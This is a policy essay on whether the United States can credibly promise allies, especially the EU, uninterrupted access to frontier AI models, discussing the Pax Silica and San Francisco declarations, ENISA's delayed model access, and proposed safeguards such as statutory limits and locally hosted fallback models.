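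The *Pax Silica Declaration* says its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. It doesn't define a trusted partner, and a government can try to provide access and still cut it off. The declaration is also a non-binding statement of intent, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

The United States also offered the EU a separate partnership on AI that June. *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*, by 李, relays American press reports that the draft was one page long and covered regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on developing and exporting AI, and investment. Some member states worried that Washington would use the partnership to promote American products.

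### Helberg's case against digital sovereignty

Jacob Helberg, in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, calls the idea that every country should build its own AI "backward and counterproductive". Helberg is the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs and designed Pax Silica. He argues mainly against a United Nations agenda, but his argument applies equally to Europe.

He thinks that if forty governments each pay for a national model, they will get forty small companies copying last year's technology in markets too small to support them. He thinks a country would do better to invent something new and buy the rest from partners it trusts. In 5G mobile networks, his example, the United States had no major maker of the core equipment, so it bought from allies and concentrated on the software and cloud services that run over the networks.

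Helberg is right about the waste, but his 5G example also supports the other side. The United States bought from allies while spending billions to remove Huawei equipment, because it didn't want a foreign government to have power over its networks. It also had several allied suppliers to choose from, and the Swedish or Finnish government could not stop all of a supplier's equipment with one order.

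He doesn't discuss cutoffs or offer a guarantee against them. But his advice to depend on trusted partners is only as good as a country's reasons for trusting them. If Washington wants other countries to stop duplicating American technology, a credible promise not to cut off service would persuade them more than an argument about the cost of duplication.

### What governments have agreed since

European access has improved, but it isn't guaranteed. In September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic had agreed in principle to provide it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that this access followed months of negotiation with Anthropic and did not include the newer version 5.1. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's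 *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A deal with Anthropic can't protect ENISA's access from an order by the US government.

In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Ten countries, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, but the EU did not. The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience, but left open how they would carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). The technology security group would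 be a natural place to negotiate rules on cutoffs.

Chavez wants to use the American AI Exports Program for such rules. Companies in the programme can get preferential export licences, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). That would help a foreign customer start a service, but Washington could still revoke the licence.

### Whether a binding promise would block a necessary halt

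The more firmly a promise binds Washington, the harder it could be to cut off a model when it is dangerous. Suppose intruders have taken over a partner country's hospital accounts and are using the model to attack other networks. If American officials had to give the hospitals a week's notice, they might also warn the intruders. Officials who feared a lawsuit or a large compensation claim might wait for better evidence while the attack spread. The promise could also lead hospitals to neglect practising without the model.

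Supporters of a promise reply that it can include narrow exceptions for emergencies, with a review after the halt has begun.

The hard part is deciding who judges whether there was an emergency. The treaty the United States broke with its embargo on Nicaragua had an exception for measures necessary to protect essential security interests. The International Court of Justice ruled that the embargo did not qualify. By then the United States had stopped taking part in the case, and it later vetoed a UN resolution calling on it to comply. The narrow exception and independent judge did not get the embargo lifted, because Nicaragua had no way to enforce the ruling.

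Washington would find it harder to ignore a penalty that the partner can impose itself, but the penalty must not punish reasonable caution, since many sensible halts will turn out to have been unnecessary. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the officials had good evidence when they ordered the halt and whether they kept it suitably narrow. The partner would penalize Washington only if the officials had failed either test.

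### What would count as a credible commitment

No single measure would be enough, but a commitment with most of these features would be much harder to break than anything Washington has offered so far:

- Congress writes the limits into the export control and sanctions laws themselves, so a president can't remove them by order.
- The partner can withdraw something valuable if Washington breaks the terms. The EU, for example, could make some of its cooperation on chipmaking equipment depend on continued service to its hospitals and power grids.
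- Reviewers whom neither government can dismiss see the evidence within days and publish their decision.
- A tested older model runs on guarded servers in the partner country, under the control of its own regulator, and can take over from the hosted one for a fixed period. This is the nearest equivalent to building satellites without Selective Availability.
- The provider signs too, because a promise by the US government doesn't stop a company from dropping a customer or running out of money.

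The local copy would help a hospital most in the first days of a cutoff, before it could win in court. It would also let Washington halt a flawed new model without stopping the hospital's work. American companies and officials may still worry that the weights will be stolen, but the theft of an older model would do less harm. Hospitals can already get this kind of protection from Chinese open-weight models, without any promise from Beijing.

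Congress is unlikely to pass such limits quickly, so the first commitments will probably be agreements that a president can revoke. A public agreement that names the covered services, requires notice and sets a penalty would still deter a cutoff over a minor dispute. Its first real test would be a serious dispute in which American officials wanted to cut off service, and it would pass if they kept the service running because of the agreement.
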